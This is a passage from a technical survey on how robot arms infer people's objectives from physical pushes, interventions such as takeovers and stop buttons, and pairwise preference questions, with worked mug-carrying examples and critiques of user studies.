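where φ lists the current features and λ sets the cost of the person's effort. The weights are a hidden part of the situation, and the person's pushes are the robot's evidence about them. The model of the person is a version of the Boltzmann formula:

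P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ)).

Here Q is the total reward still obtainable after the push if the robot does everything right from then on.

Computing Q for every possible θ takes too long for an arm that must react under someone's hand, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplify the problem. The robot plans as if it will know θ at the next time step, which separates learning from planning but means that it never moves just to find out how the person will react. It keeps one best guess, θ̂, instead of a probability for every set of weights. It also scores whole trajectories instead of torques, which requires a grounding that turns the push into the path the person intended:

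ξH = ξR + μA⁻¹U.

ξR is the robot's planned path and ξH is the intended one. U contains the person's torque at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times. The number μ sets how far a push bends the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. The rule comes from Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot simply followed the bent path, which took people less effort than impedance control alone.

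The choice of A affects how much the robot learns. Suppose path P has three points between its fixed ends, all at height 2, and someone presses the middle point down to 0. If A measures the distance between paths point by point, the other two points stay where they are, and the average height falls by 0.67. If A compares velocities, which ties each point to its neighbours, the outer points drop to 1 and the average falls by 1.33, so the robot learns twice as much about height from the same displacement. Bajcsy and colleagues used a version of A based on acceleration, and Losey and colleagues later used velocity. In both cases the designer, rather than the person making the correction, chose the shape of the bend.

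The robot can now score the intended path:

P(ξH | ξR, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξH) − λ‖ξH − ξR‖²).

Φ adds up the features along a path, and the squared distance between the two paths stands in for effort. Laplace's method replaces the usual sum over all possible paths with an approximation centred on the robot's current path, which gives

P(ξH | ξR, θ) ≈ exp(θ · (Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)) − λ‖ξH − ξR‖²).

The approximation means the robot has to compare only two paths, but it assumes the current path is close to the best one even though the person is pushing the robot away from it.

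The last ingredient is a prior, a bell curve around the robot's initial guess with variance α. Combining it with the evidence and solving for the most probable weights gives the update rule

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)).

A feature gains weight if its value is higher on the intended path than on the robot's own path, and loses weight if its value is lower. The effort penalty drops out because it does not depend on θ. The variance α becomes the learning rate, so a robot that starts with more uncertainty about the weights changes them more after each push. If nobody pushes, U is zero and the weights stay the same, so the robot learns nothing from the timing of people's corrections.

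After each update the robot replans its path and follows it under impedance control. Losey and colleagues tested in simulation how much the approximations reduced performance. On a small task with a person whose behaviour matched the model, the rule had a normalised performance loss of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a slower method that kept a full belief over two candidate objectives.

### A clean push and a clumsy one

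In the mug example, the features in Φ are the negatives of the height cost and the laptop exposure, so P has features (−2, −2) and Q has (0, −2). A clean push from P to Q changes the features by (2, 0), and the rule adds α(2, 0) to the weights. If the weights start at (0, 0) and α is 0.5, they become (1, 0). The two low paths, Q and S, now tie for best, so the robot lowers the mug.

People rarely push a robot arm in exactly one direction. Suppose the person's hand also drags the mug sideways, which cuts the laptop exposure by 0.5. The change in features is now (2, 0.5), and the weights become (1, 0.25). S is now better than Q, so the robot starts to steer around the laptop, even though the person was happy for it to cross over. On a real arm, the detour might bring the mug too close to the person, who would then have to push again to undo the effect of the first push.

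### Tests on a real arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten technically trained people and an arm with seven joints. In three tasks, the arm carried a cup tilted so that it could spill, too high above a table, or over a laptop. Each person attempted every task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control. The researchers chose the objective, showed participants the desired path, and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little physical intervention as possible.

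In all three tasks, participants used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned, and the robot came closer to the desired behaviour. Participants also rated each robot on a seven-point scale, where higher scores are better.

| What participants rated | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
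| It worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| They could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response did not surprise them | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences in the first three rows were significant, but those in the two measures of predictability were not. One participant said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The tests on force and time treated 120 attempts by ten people as independent observations, which overstates the evidence. The analysis of the ratings accounted for repeated answers from the same person and found equally clear differences. A more important limitation is that each task had only one unknown weight, so a sideways drag could not teach the robot anything about a second feature. The study therefore shows that pushes are informative, but not that a robot can tell which feature a push is about.

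### One feature at a time

In 2018 the same researchers proposed a remedy, which Losey and colleagues describe more fully. The robot assumes that at any moment the person is trying to change only one feature. Ideally, it would calculate how changing each weight would shift the features of its best path, then find the shift that most resembles the push. That takes too long during a task, so it updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. After the clumsy push, the robot keeps the 2 and discards the 0.5. The weights become (1, 0), just as they would after a clean push. The person can still correct another feature a moment later.

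The rule fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one. Someone who wants the mug slightly lower might swing the arm sideways and change the features by (0.5, 1). The robot then updates only the laptop weight and learns nothing about height, which is worse than updating both. The rule also discards information when the person means to change two features. Moving the mug from P to S changes the features by (2, 2), but the robot can use only one of the changes. The comparison also depends on units, since measuring height in centimetres instead of metres would make its changes look a hundred times larger. Losey and colleagues therefore put all features on a common scale.

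In one simulation, a person who wanted the mug lower also tended to pull it towards their own body. They corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature at once, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. Both methods performed identically when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

A study with 12 people gave more mixed results. In one task the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants how each robot would interpret their corrections, which ordinary users would not know. When both the height and the angle were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave the robot a more accurate reward function. When only the height was wrong, this method better preserved the correct cup angle but was significantly worse at learning the height. A likely reason is that the robot discarded the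 change in height whenever the push tilted the cup more than it lowered it.

In both tasks, the rule caused fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo their corrections. But they did not push for significantly less time or with significantly less force, and the performance loss of the arm's actual motion showed no overall difference. The main benefit was therefore in the learned weights.

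### What the update takes for granted

Both versions of the rule depend on five assumptions, any of which could fail while someone is correcting the mug.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The person pushes deliberately | Their elbow knocks the arm as they reach for a pen |
| The push improves the path straight away | They have to lift the mug over the laptop's screen before they can lower it |
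| They trade effort against a better path | They are tired and stop pushing before the mug is as low as they want |
| The deformation rule correctly guesses the rest of the path | They want the mug low only where it passes their face |
| Each push is independent of the others | Their second push only undoes a tilt that the first one caused |

A robot can limit the damage from an accidental push by tracking how sure it is of each weight. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) does this with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate together with its uncertainty. Suppose the robot has already learned the laptop weight well, so its variance is a tenth of the height weight's. The clumsy push would then change the weights by α(2, 0.05) instead of α(2, 0.5). Losey and O'Malley reported that tracking uncertainty led to faster learning, and their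 robot also used it to gather information and avoid risk. Tracking uncertainty about the weights does not help if the push concerns a feature the robot has no weight for, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*.

### Pushes that make sense together

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that violates both the assumption that pushes are independent and the assumption that each one immediately improves the path. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push in the right direction also squeezes or stretches the bag, and a push on the other arm then restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone infers that the person does not care about the bag's shape.

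Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of K pushes instead:

D(θ) = Σ δᴷ⁻ᵗ × R(ξₜ; θ) − γ Σ ‖uₜ‖².

R(ξₜ; θ) is the reward of the path after push t, δ reduces the influence of earlier pushes, and γ sets how heavily effort is penalized. The probability of the sequence is exp(D(θ)) divided by the exponential of the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could reach under the same θ.

With this division, a push that temporarily makes things worse need not count against a hypothesis about what the person wants. Suppose that squeezing the bag lowers the reward by one unit for a person who cares about its shape. By itself, this makes the hypothesis that the person cares about the shape about 2.7 times less likely than if they had left the arm alone. But if every way of moving the bag to the right place involves the same squeeze, the best possible score also falls by one unit, and the two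 effects cancel. The division also makes the person's effort informative again. If the person could have satisfied some objective with much less pushing, the best possible score for that objective is higher, so the observed sequence makes that objective less likely.

Finding the best sequence is slow, so the robot computes the scores for a set of candidate weights before the task begins. Nine people corrected the two arms in five attempts each, and the robot had to identify the intended objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the pushes as a sequence and 31% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it treated them as independent. Learning only from the final path gave 53%, and the robot can do that only after all the corrections are over.

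In an online navigation task with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections when people corrected one robot, but much less informative when they corrected two, so the sequence matters most when people cannot fix everything at once. The experiment with the bag also shows this clearly, although it involved choosing among only three objectives, which is much easier than estimating weights that can take any value.

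### Training the update on imperfect people

A clumsy push does little harm if it still moves the robot's weights closer to the right ones. Mehta, Meng and colleagues, in *StROL*, a method from 2023, turned this condition into a design goal. If e is the difference between the true weights and the robot's estimate, and g is the change suggested by a push before multiplying by α, the error shrinks whenever

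α²‖g‖² < 2α(e · g).

Suppose the right weights for the mug are (1, 0), the robot starts from (0, 0), and it also has a fixed penalty for long paths, so the size of the weights matters. With α = 0.5, the clumsy push changes the weights to (1, 0.25) and reduces the error from 1 to 0.25. With α = 1, the same push changes them to (2, 0.5) and increases the error from 1 to about 1.12. A robot that learns this fast can swing back and forth as the person corrects each overreaction.

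*StROL* adds a correction term to g so that more pushes satisfy the condition. A neural network learns this term before the robot interacts with anyone, by training on simulated people whose objectives come from a prior and whose pushes contain errors. The term can never be larger than the original g.

Twelve people used the method to teach a robot arm three tasks with a cup, a plate and a pitcher of water. They spent less time correcting the robot than with either of two older rules, and the performance loss was lower. One older rule updated one feature at a time, and the other did not learn from pushes that matched no known feature. With both older rules, some participants gave up after a few corrections.

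The training prior already contained the objectives for two of the three tasks. The researchers averaged their results over all three, so we can't tell how well people could teach the arm something unexpected. In simulations, the method needed accurate information about either people's objectives or the errors they make. A simulated arm trained with the wrong prior performed about as well as the older rules. Mehta and colleagues also warn that too strong a learned correction may prevent people from teaching objectives the designer did not expect.

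### Guessing less about the path

The original rule bends the path around one push to estimate the path the person intended, then finds weights that explain it. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, remove the need for this intended path. They describe the robot's whole motion with a few adjustable parameters, such as the centre and radius of a stirring movement. They assume that the person pushes in proportion to the difference between the robot's path and the one they want, so the robot can adjust the parameters directly, without replanning. In a simple simulation, an update took 0.022 milliseconds, compared with 86.3 milliseconds for a method that learned an objective and replanned.

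The method also tolerated some errors in its model of the person. In one simulation, a person pushed based on the arm's actual position rather than its planned path. The robot's total cost was 24.4% of that for a robot that yielded to pushes without learning, compared with 14.7% when the person's behavior matched the model.

Twelve people then corrected a robot with three joints. When the path was wrong, this method led to lower costs and less time spent pushing than either bending the path near each push or yielding without learning. The results were mixed when the path was right but the timing was wrong. Participants found it hard to change the robot's speed, partly because they had to match both the rhythm of a movement and its starting point. The method of Bajcsy and colleagues was not designed to learn preferences about timing.

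Some recent systems use corrections without learning a reward function from them. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), a person holds a handle and pushes on the robot while its policy keeps running. The system trains a second policy on the recorded movements and forces to adjust the first. In *PAKT* (2026), the person holds down a button to pause the policy, guides the arm by hand or with a controller, and adds the recording to the robot's training data. These systems do not have to guess which feature the person had in mind, but, like behaviour cloning, they do not estimate the person's objective.

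### Pushing and speaking

The person with the mug could also resolve the ambiguity by saying "keep it lower" as they push. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines the two signals. One call to a language model picks out the features the person's words refer to. A second call estimates how much the weight on each of those features should change and how confident the robot should be in that estimate. Both calls also receive a description of the scene and of how the push changed the features.

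For each feature i, the update is equivalent to a weighted average:

change in θᵢ = wᵢ × vᵢ × ΔΦᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × mᵢ, with wᵢ = σᵢ² / (vᵢ + σᵢ²).

ΔΦᵢ is how much the push changes feature i, and vᵢ is the prior variance of that feature's weight. Their product is the update that the push would cause by itself. The person's words suggest a change of mᵢ, with uncertainty σᵢ². Vague words give a large σᵢ², so the robot relies more on the push. If the person did not refer to a feature, its vᵢ becomes very small and its weight hardly changes.

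For the clumsy push, suppose the height weight has a variance of 0.5 and the language model suggests raising the weight by 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.5. The push alone would raise it by 1, so the combined update is halfway between, at 0.8. The person's words don't mention the laptop, so the variance of the laptop weight might fall to 0.005. With no confident suggestion from the language model, the sideways drag would then change the laptop weight by only about 0.0025. Updating one feature at a time would also have ignored the drag, but it would have failed if the drag had been larger than the intended change. *QuickLAP* can use the person's words to identify the smaller change as the intended one.

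In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, *QuickLAP* reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.594 with physical corrections alone to 0.076. The improvement was much smaller with real people. When fifteen participants corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel while speaking, the error was 0.46 with *QuickLAP* and 0.58 with physical corrections alone. A version that updated the weights only from the language model's suggestions had an error of 0.57, although the model still received information about the physical correction. *QuickLAP*'s error was significantly lower than both.

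The simulated people used phrases that closely matched the robot's features, whereas real participants often said things like "move to the right lane". One told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Participants rated *QuickLAP* as more understandable and collaborative than learning from physical corrections alone, but its ratings for ease of use and predictability were not significantly higher.

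The researchers also ran a pilot study with 12 expert users and a real robot arm, in which both versions that used language learned more accurately than the one that used physical corrections alone. But the experts moved the arm with a hand-held controller, so neither study tested speech together with pushes on the arm itself. Speed would also be a problem for the mug, because recording, transcribing and interpreting each remark took about three to six seconds, and the arm in the 2017 study completed its entire motion in 15 seconds.

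## The decision to intervene

An intervention is any act that interrupts the robot, whether the person pushes it, takes over its controls or stops it. The update rules for pushes start once a person's hand is on the robot's arm, after the person has decided whether and when to step in. A robot that uses the rule of Bajcsy and colleagues therefore learns nothing from a supervisor who watches the whole motion and is happy with it. Other methods treat the decision to intervene as evidence, so they need a model of how people make it.

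### Stopping the robot or letting it continue

As Jeon and colleagues describe it, a stop button gives the person a choice between letting the robot finish its plan and halting it where it is.

Suppose the robot is halfway along P, the high path over the laptop, and has almost reached the laptop. If the person stops it there, they get no coffee and lose one unit, whatever else they care about. Someone who cares only about height has already lost one of P's two units. Stopping and continuing both give them a total of −2, so they stop the robot half the time. Someone who cares only about the laptop has lost nothing yet, so stopping gives them −1 and continuing gives them −2. With β = 1 and equal priors, the robot can learn from either choice.

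| What the person does | Probability if only height matters | Probability if only the laptop matters | Posterior for "the laptop matters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the robot | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.594 |
| Lets it continue | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.350 |

Here the robot learns more from silence than from a stop, but this assumes that the person is watching. If there is a 50% chance that they are looking at their phone, the posterior after silence is 0.458, much closer to the prior. The posterior after a stop is still 0.594, because only someone who was watching could have pressed the button.

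A robot can also count the same silence more than once. If it treated ten successive moments as ten separate choices with these probabilities, the posterior would fall to 0.002, even though the person may have decided only once to let the robot carry on. A stop does not show the robot which path the person would have preferred. People may also press the button because of a false belief about the robot or the scene, as a later section explains.

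### Silence as approval

Robots that imitate people especially need interventions, because a small error takes the robot into a situation that the demonstrations did not cover, where it makes a larger error, and so on. A supervisor who takes over at that point provides data from the situations the robot handles badly, without having to perform the whole task. For most of the recording, however, the supervisor does not intervene.

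*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats periods when the person does not intervene as approval. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the moment of intervention as a threshold on the person's tolerance for error, which separates acceptable robot actions from unacceptable ones. If someone lets the robot carry a mug 20 centimetres above the table but takes over at 30, their limit lies between those heights. Approval here means only that the motion was good enough, so the robot should not infer that 20 centimetres is the person's favourite height.

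Other methods differ in how much they infer when a person doesn't intervene. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) compares its method with others, including HG-DAgger (2019), IWR (2020), Sirius (2023) and RLIF (2023).

| Method | What it does with a takeover | What it does with silence |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the person's actions | Ignores it |
| IWR and Sirius | Copy the person's actions | Copy the robot's own actions, with a different weight |
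| RLIF | Gives a negative reward where the person took over | Gives a reward of zero |
| Spencer and colleagues | Puts the robot's behaviour beyond the person's tolerance | Puts it within the person's tolerance |
| MILE | Infers that the person's action was clearly better than what they expected from the robot | Infers that it was not better by enough to justify the effort |

Copying the person's actions assumes that those actions are right for the situation in which the person took over. *Compliant Residual DAgger* and *PAKT*, the recent systems that train directly on recorded corrections, make this assumption. It is weaker than assuming that the person gave a perfect demonstration, but a takeover often starts from a bad position. Someone who grabs the robot's arm just before it knocks over a vase shows the robot how to recover, but may never show it a good way to carry a mug past a vase.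 Copying the robot's own uninterrupted actions is riskier still, because it treats everything the person tolerated or failed to notice as an example to follow.

A robot can respond to an intervention without training on it. MIT's *Robotic helper making mistakes?* describes a 2025 framework from MIT and NVIDIA in which a user can nudge the arm, point to an object or trace a path on a screen. The robot uses this feedback to choose its behaviour immediately, without new data or retraining.

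### Deciding whether it is worth the effort

Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that people take over when they predict that the robot is about to do something bad, and that they are more likely to do so the worse the outcome would be. A robot reaching quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter is more likely to prompt a takeover than one reaching towards a plastic jar.

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the person expects after action a in situation s. If they would take action a themselves, the probability that they step in is

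P(step in | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. The model uses the person's expectation because the person has to decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action. It then averages over the actions the person might take, assuming they choose by the Boltzmann formula.

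Suppose the mug has passed the laptop and is still high, and that lowering it now would save two units for someone who cares about height. If this person expects the robot to stay high and c is 1, they step in with probability Φ(1), or 0.841. If they think there is an even chance that the robot will lower the mug by itself, the probability drops to 0.5. If they expect the robot to stay high but the controller is across the room, so c is 3, the probability is 0.159.

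The effort also determines how much the robot can learn from silence. With c at 1, someone who does not care about height is 5.3 times as likely to stay silent as someone who does. With c at 3, the ratio is only 1.2, because both would usually leave the controller where it is.

MILE learns the person's policy directly instead of a reward function. Under the Boltzmann formula, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities, so Korkmaz and Bıyık can replace Q with the policy. They train the policy alongside a second neural network that represents what the person expects of the robot. Half of the training objective measures how well the model predicts whether the person steps in, and the other half measures how well it predicts what they do when they take over. After training, the robot keeps only the policy.

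In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or outperformed the other methods after 15 episodes. This comparison favours MILE because the simulated supervisors decided when to intervene according to its own model. Better evidence comes from a test in which a real robot arm had to push an octagonal block through a tightly fitting hole and a person could take over with a game controller. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

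Ten people then supervised the same task, taking over about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than both a rule that always predicted no takeover and a neural network trained on takeovers from earlier rounds. However, the researchers set c by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, so the experiments did not measure how people weigh effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık also note that their model assumes people correctly predict the robot's behaviour and considers only the current situation, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers.

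### Sixty people supervising a robot

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three common assumptions about supervisors: that they correct a robot only when it clearly departs from the task, that they accurately predict when it will fail, and that they trade physical effort against precision.

Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 pick-and-place trials. The robot had to put circles, squares, triangles and rectangles into holes of the matching colour, and participants could grab the arm and redirect it whenever they chose. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus, but it followed a fixed programme and everyone received the full bonus.

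For half the participants, the robot's planned motion would have succeeded in 75% of trials, and for the other half in 25%. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour and half missed every hole. Each participant saw one of three styles of motion, with ten people in each of the six combinations of style and success rate. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated its direction so that an observer could identify the target early, and illegible motion first headed towards other targets.

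The researchers expected people to trust the more competent robot and so correct it later. With predictable and legible motion, people corrected it earlier instead. Divergence in the table measures how far the targets suggested by the robot's motion before the intervention were from the correct target, so a lower value means people intervened over a smaller apparent error.

| Average at the first correction | Predictable, 25% robot | Predictable, 75% robot | Legible, 25% robot | Legible, 75% robot |
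|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.0078 | 0.0051 | 0.0075 | 0.0047 |
| Time since the robot started | 14.3 s | 13.5 s | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Share of the path still to go | 4.6% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 16.1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and react to any sign that it may disappoint them, while they give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. This is hard to explain with a fixed threshold. It is also hard to explain with MILE, because someone who expects good actions from a robot should see less reason to take over. MILE could fit the result only if people also tolerated less from the better robot, which would mean a different value of c.

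The evidence has two weaknesses. The tests treated 1,950 corrections by 60 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. They also combined necessary and unnecessary corrections. The study's rates imply that about a quarter of the corrections of the 75% robot were unnecessary, compared with fewer than 1% for the 25% robot. If people make unnecessary corrections earlier, this could explain part of the gap in timing.

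### Missed failures and needless corrections

The study reports that when people supervised the 75% robot, they corrected 9.8% of the motions that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% when they supervised the 25% robot. A later description by the same group also reports that people corrected more of these motions with the 75% robot.

The study's figures for missed corrections conflict. It reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the 25% robot's planned failures and 2.8% of the 75% robot's. These rates can be checked against the number of trials in which people corrected the robot, which was 1,411 of 1,920 for the 25% robot and 539 of 1,920 for the 75% robot.

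| | 25% robot | 75% robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures | 1,440 | 480 |
| Trials without a correction | 509 | 1,381 |
| Missed failures, using the reported rates | 162 | 13 |
| Share of uncorrected trials that would then be failures | 32% | 1% |
| Share that the study reports | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Missed failures, if the two rates belong to the opposite robots | 40 | 54 |
| Share of uncorrected trials that would then be failures | 8% | 4% |

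Swapping the two missed-correction rates gives shares close to the reported ones, but only if the labels on those shares are also the wrong way round. The swapped rates also fit the number of corrections better. For the 25% robot, they predict 1,409, almost exactly the actual number, while the rates as reported predict 1,287. They fit the 75% robot less closely, predicting 568 corrections when there were 539.

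The group's later description does not mention missed corrections, so it does not resolve the conflict. People's error rates differed with the robot's competency, but it is uncertain which robot's failures they missed more often. This uncertainty weakens the study's advice to be more cautious about reading silence as approval when the robot is highly competent, because that advice relies on the disputed shares. The difference between those shares was also no longer significant once the researchers left out each person's first four trials.

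Whichever way round the labels should be, the reported shares imply that a participant's silence was good evidence that the robot was succeeding. Only about 4–7% of uncorrected trials were failures, although the robots had planned to fail in 25% or 75% of all trials. But the participants were paid, had no other task, and could usually recognise a failure from the colour of a hole. Someone answering email while a robot works behind them will miss more failures.

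The evidence for the third assumption was weak. Wang and colleagues measured effort as the torque that people applied over the course of a correction, and precision as how close they brought the gripper to the correct position and angle. The two were positively correlated in all six groups, which the researchers took as support for a trade-off between effort and precision. But the correlation was only 0.18 when the 25% robot moved predictably and 0.17 when it moved illegibly. In the other four groups it was between 0.01 and 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero given the number of corrections. A robot should therefore not assume that a correction made with more effort is more precise.

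### Using the moment of intervention

A robot can learn from the timing of an intervention before it knows which way the person is pushing. Suppose that as the robot follows P, someone who cares about height has a 60% chance of intervening during the first half and a 20% chance during the second. Someone who cares about the laptop has a 10% chance during the first half and a 60% chance during the second, when the mug approaches the screen. With equal priors, an intervention in the second half means there is a 75% chance that the person cares about the laptop.

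Wang and colleagues estimated such probabilities from data in their 2026 paper on correction timing. They used 3,585 corrections by 120 people and attributed them to the 2025 study, which had reported only 60 participants. They trained a neural network to predict the moment of the first correction from seven features of the robot's motion so far, including how directly it was heading for the target, how smoothly it moved and how legible it was. For comparison, they trained the same network only on how efficient the robot's path was becoming, a feature that represents the usual Boltzmann account.

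The network with seven features predicted corrections more accurately, especially when the data included late corrections. This suggests that people respond to more than lost efficiency. It is weaker evidence against the Boltzmann formula, because the formula would also predict responses to smoothness or legibility if a person's reward included them.

When the robot used only where the person grasped the gripper and how they first moved it, adding the timing of the correction improved its estimate of the intended target for corrections that began within the first 90% of the path. When the researchers included later corrections too, adding timing made the estimate worse, because by then people were grasping the gripper close to the target. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because they usually released the gripper very near the right hole.

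### What happened before the takeover

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use the motion before the takeover in a different way. They turn each correction into a set of comparisons and learn a value function V, which scores the robot's state at each moment relative to a possible target. The probability that the person prefers moment a to moment b is

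P(a preferred to b) = Φ((V(a) − V(b)) / σ),

where σ sets how noisy the comparisons are.

Comparisons from after the takeover are straightforward, because the person presumably prefers their correction to what the robot was about to do. One version compares the two whole paths. Another matches the paths at 30 points and compares each pair.

The researchers tested two hypotheses about the robot's motion before the takeover. Under steady decline, each moment is worse than the one before it until the person steps in. Under peak then drop, the value rises while the robot appears to make progress, then falls as it goes wrong. A mug that comes down properly from the cabinet and then turns towards the laptop fits the second hypothesis better. The data do not include the time of the peak, so the method alternates between estimating it and fitting V.

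A robot can assume that its motion got steadily worse before a takeover and still read silence as approval. The person may have found every moment before the takeover acceptable, but each less so than the last, until the motion crossed their threshold. Assuming a steady decline lets the robot rank these moments, whereas Spencer and colleagues' method would only class them all as acceptable.

The researchers used 876 corrections from the same 120 people, all from the first 90% of the robot's path. They tested how well each V identified the correct target on a grid with points one centimetre apart, and how well it predicted the time left before the person stepped in. The results below come from the runs they used to choose their settings, and lower is better in both columns.

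| Source of the comparisons | Error in identifying the target (divergence) | Average error in forecasting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak then drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The correction best showed where the person wanted the shape to go, while the motion before it was most useful for predicting when they would step in. The steady-decline hypothesis did better than the more elaborate one on both tasks. In both cases, comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing moments far apart, which suggests that an intervention gives more information about recent changes than about the whole motion. A weighted sum of features did much worse than a neural network. With steady decline, its error in identifying the target was 2.095, compared with 0.159 for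 the network.

Wang and Fitzgerald then combined steady decline with the point-by-point comparisons, keeping a separate value function for each. The combination identified targets and forecast corrections significantly better than a baseline derived from MILE, but it did neither significantly better than steady decline alone. It performed about as well on people whose corrections were not in its training data, while the baseline became significantly worse at identifying those people's targets.

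This is only a partial test of MILE, because MILE learns a policy and the researchers had to rebuild it around two value functions. They also chose the forecasting settings by testing their own methods, then applied the same settings to MILE. The tasks were easier than the ones a working robot would face. The methods had the correct targets during both training and forecasting. Every motion in the data ended in a correction, so the forecasts had to predict when a person would step in, but not whether they would. The researchers have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is not known whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

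## Learning from pairwise preference queries

Wang and Fitzgerald had to construct their comparisons from corrections. A robot can also ask for comparisons directly by showing a person two trajectories and asking which is better. The person does not need the skill to move a robot arm or the alertness to stop it in time. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a robot that asks poor questions learns very little.

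### What one answer rules out

For two trajectories A and B, the Boltzmann formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × θ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)))).

Φ adds up the features along a trajectory, as it did for pushes, and only the difference between the two totals affects the answer. If people were perfectly reliable, each answer would let the robot discard all the weights on one side of the line θ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) = 0. With a finite β, the robot only assigns those weights a lower probability.

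In the mug example, the features of Q and R differ by (2, −2), so someone who prefers Q to R probably gives height a larger weight than the laptop. The features of Q and P differ by (2, 0), because both paths cross the laptop. Someone who prefers Q to P probably gives height a positive weight, but the answer gives no direct information about the laptop.

The robot also learns much more when the person prefers Q to R than when they prefer Q to P. With β = 1 and equal priors, the first answer raises the probability of "height matters" to 0.881, as before. The second raises it only to 0.638, as in the joystick example, because someone who cares only about the laptop would pick Q over P half the time.

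A fixed list of trajectories also limits what the robot can ask. Even with perfectly reliable answers about the four mug paths, it could not find out whether height matters twice or ten times as much as the laptop. It would need a new pair of paths that trades a little height for a lot of exposure. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the robot compute such pairs itself, as continuous trajectories that obey the physics of the system. In a driving task, their method found the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories.

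### Choosing the question

Sadigh and colleagues choose questions by volume removal. The robot draws a sample of plausible weights from its current belief. For each candidate pair, it calculates how likely each answer would be under each set of weights, and averages the results. It then asks about the pair whose answer should remove the most probability from the belief before rescaling. If p is the average probability that the person picks the first option, the robot looks for the pair with the highest value of

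1 − p² − (1 − p)².

This score is highest when p is one half, so volume removal favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict. But an answer can be unpredictable because the person can't tell the options apart. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score, although either answer would teach the robot nothing. They suggest that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually stops at some other pair first. In their example of a bad question, a robot that does not know how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

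They propose choosing the question with the highest information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which is high when the person finds the choice hard. The table compares the two criteria for the mug, with β = 1 and equal priors.

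| Question | Chance of picking the first option if only height matters | Chance if only the laptop matters | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q or R | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Q or P | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.427 | 0.129 |
| S or P | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Q or an exact copy of Q | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

Volume removal cannot distinguish the best question from the worst. Information gain also assigns no value to the question "S or P", which is easy to answer but pointless.

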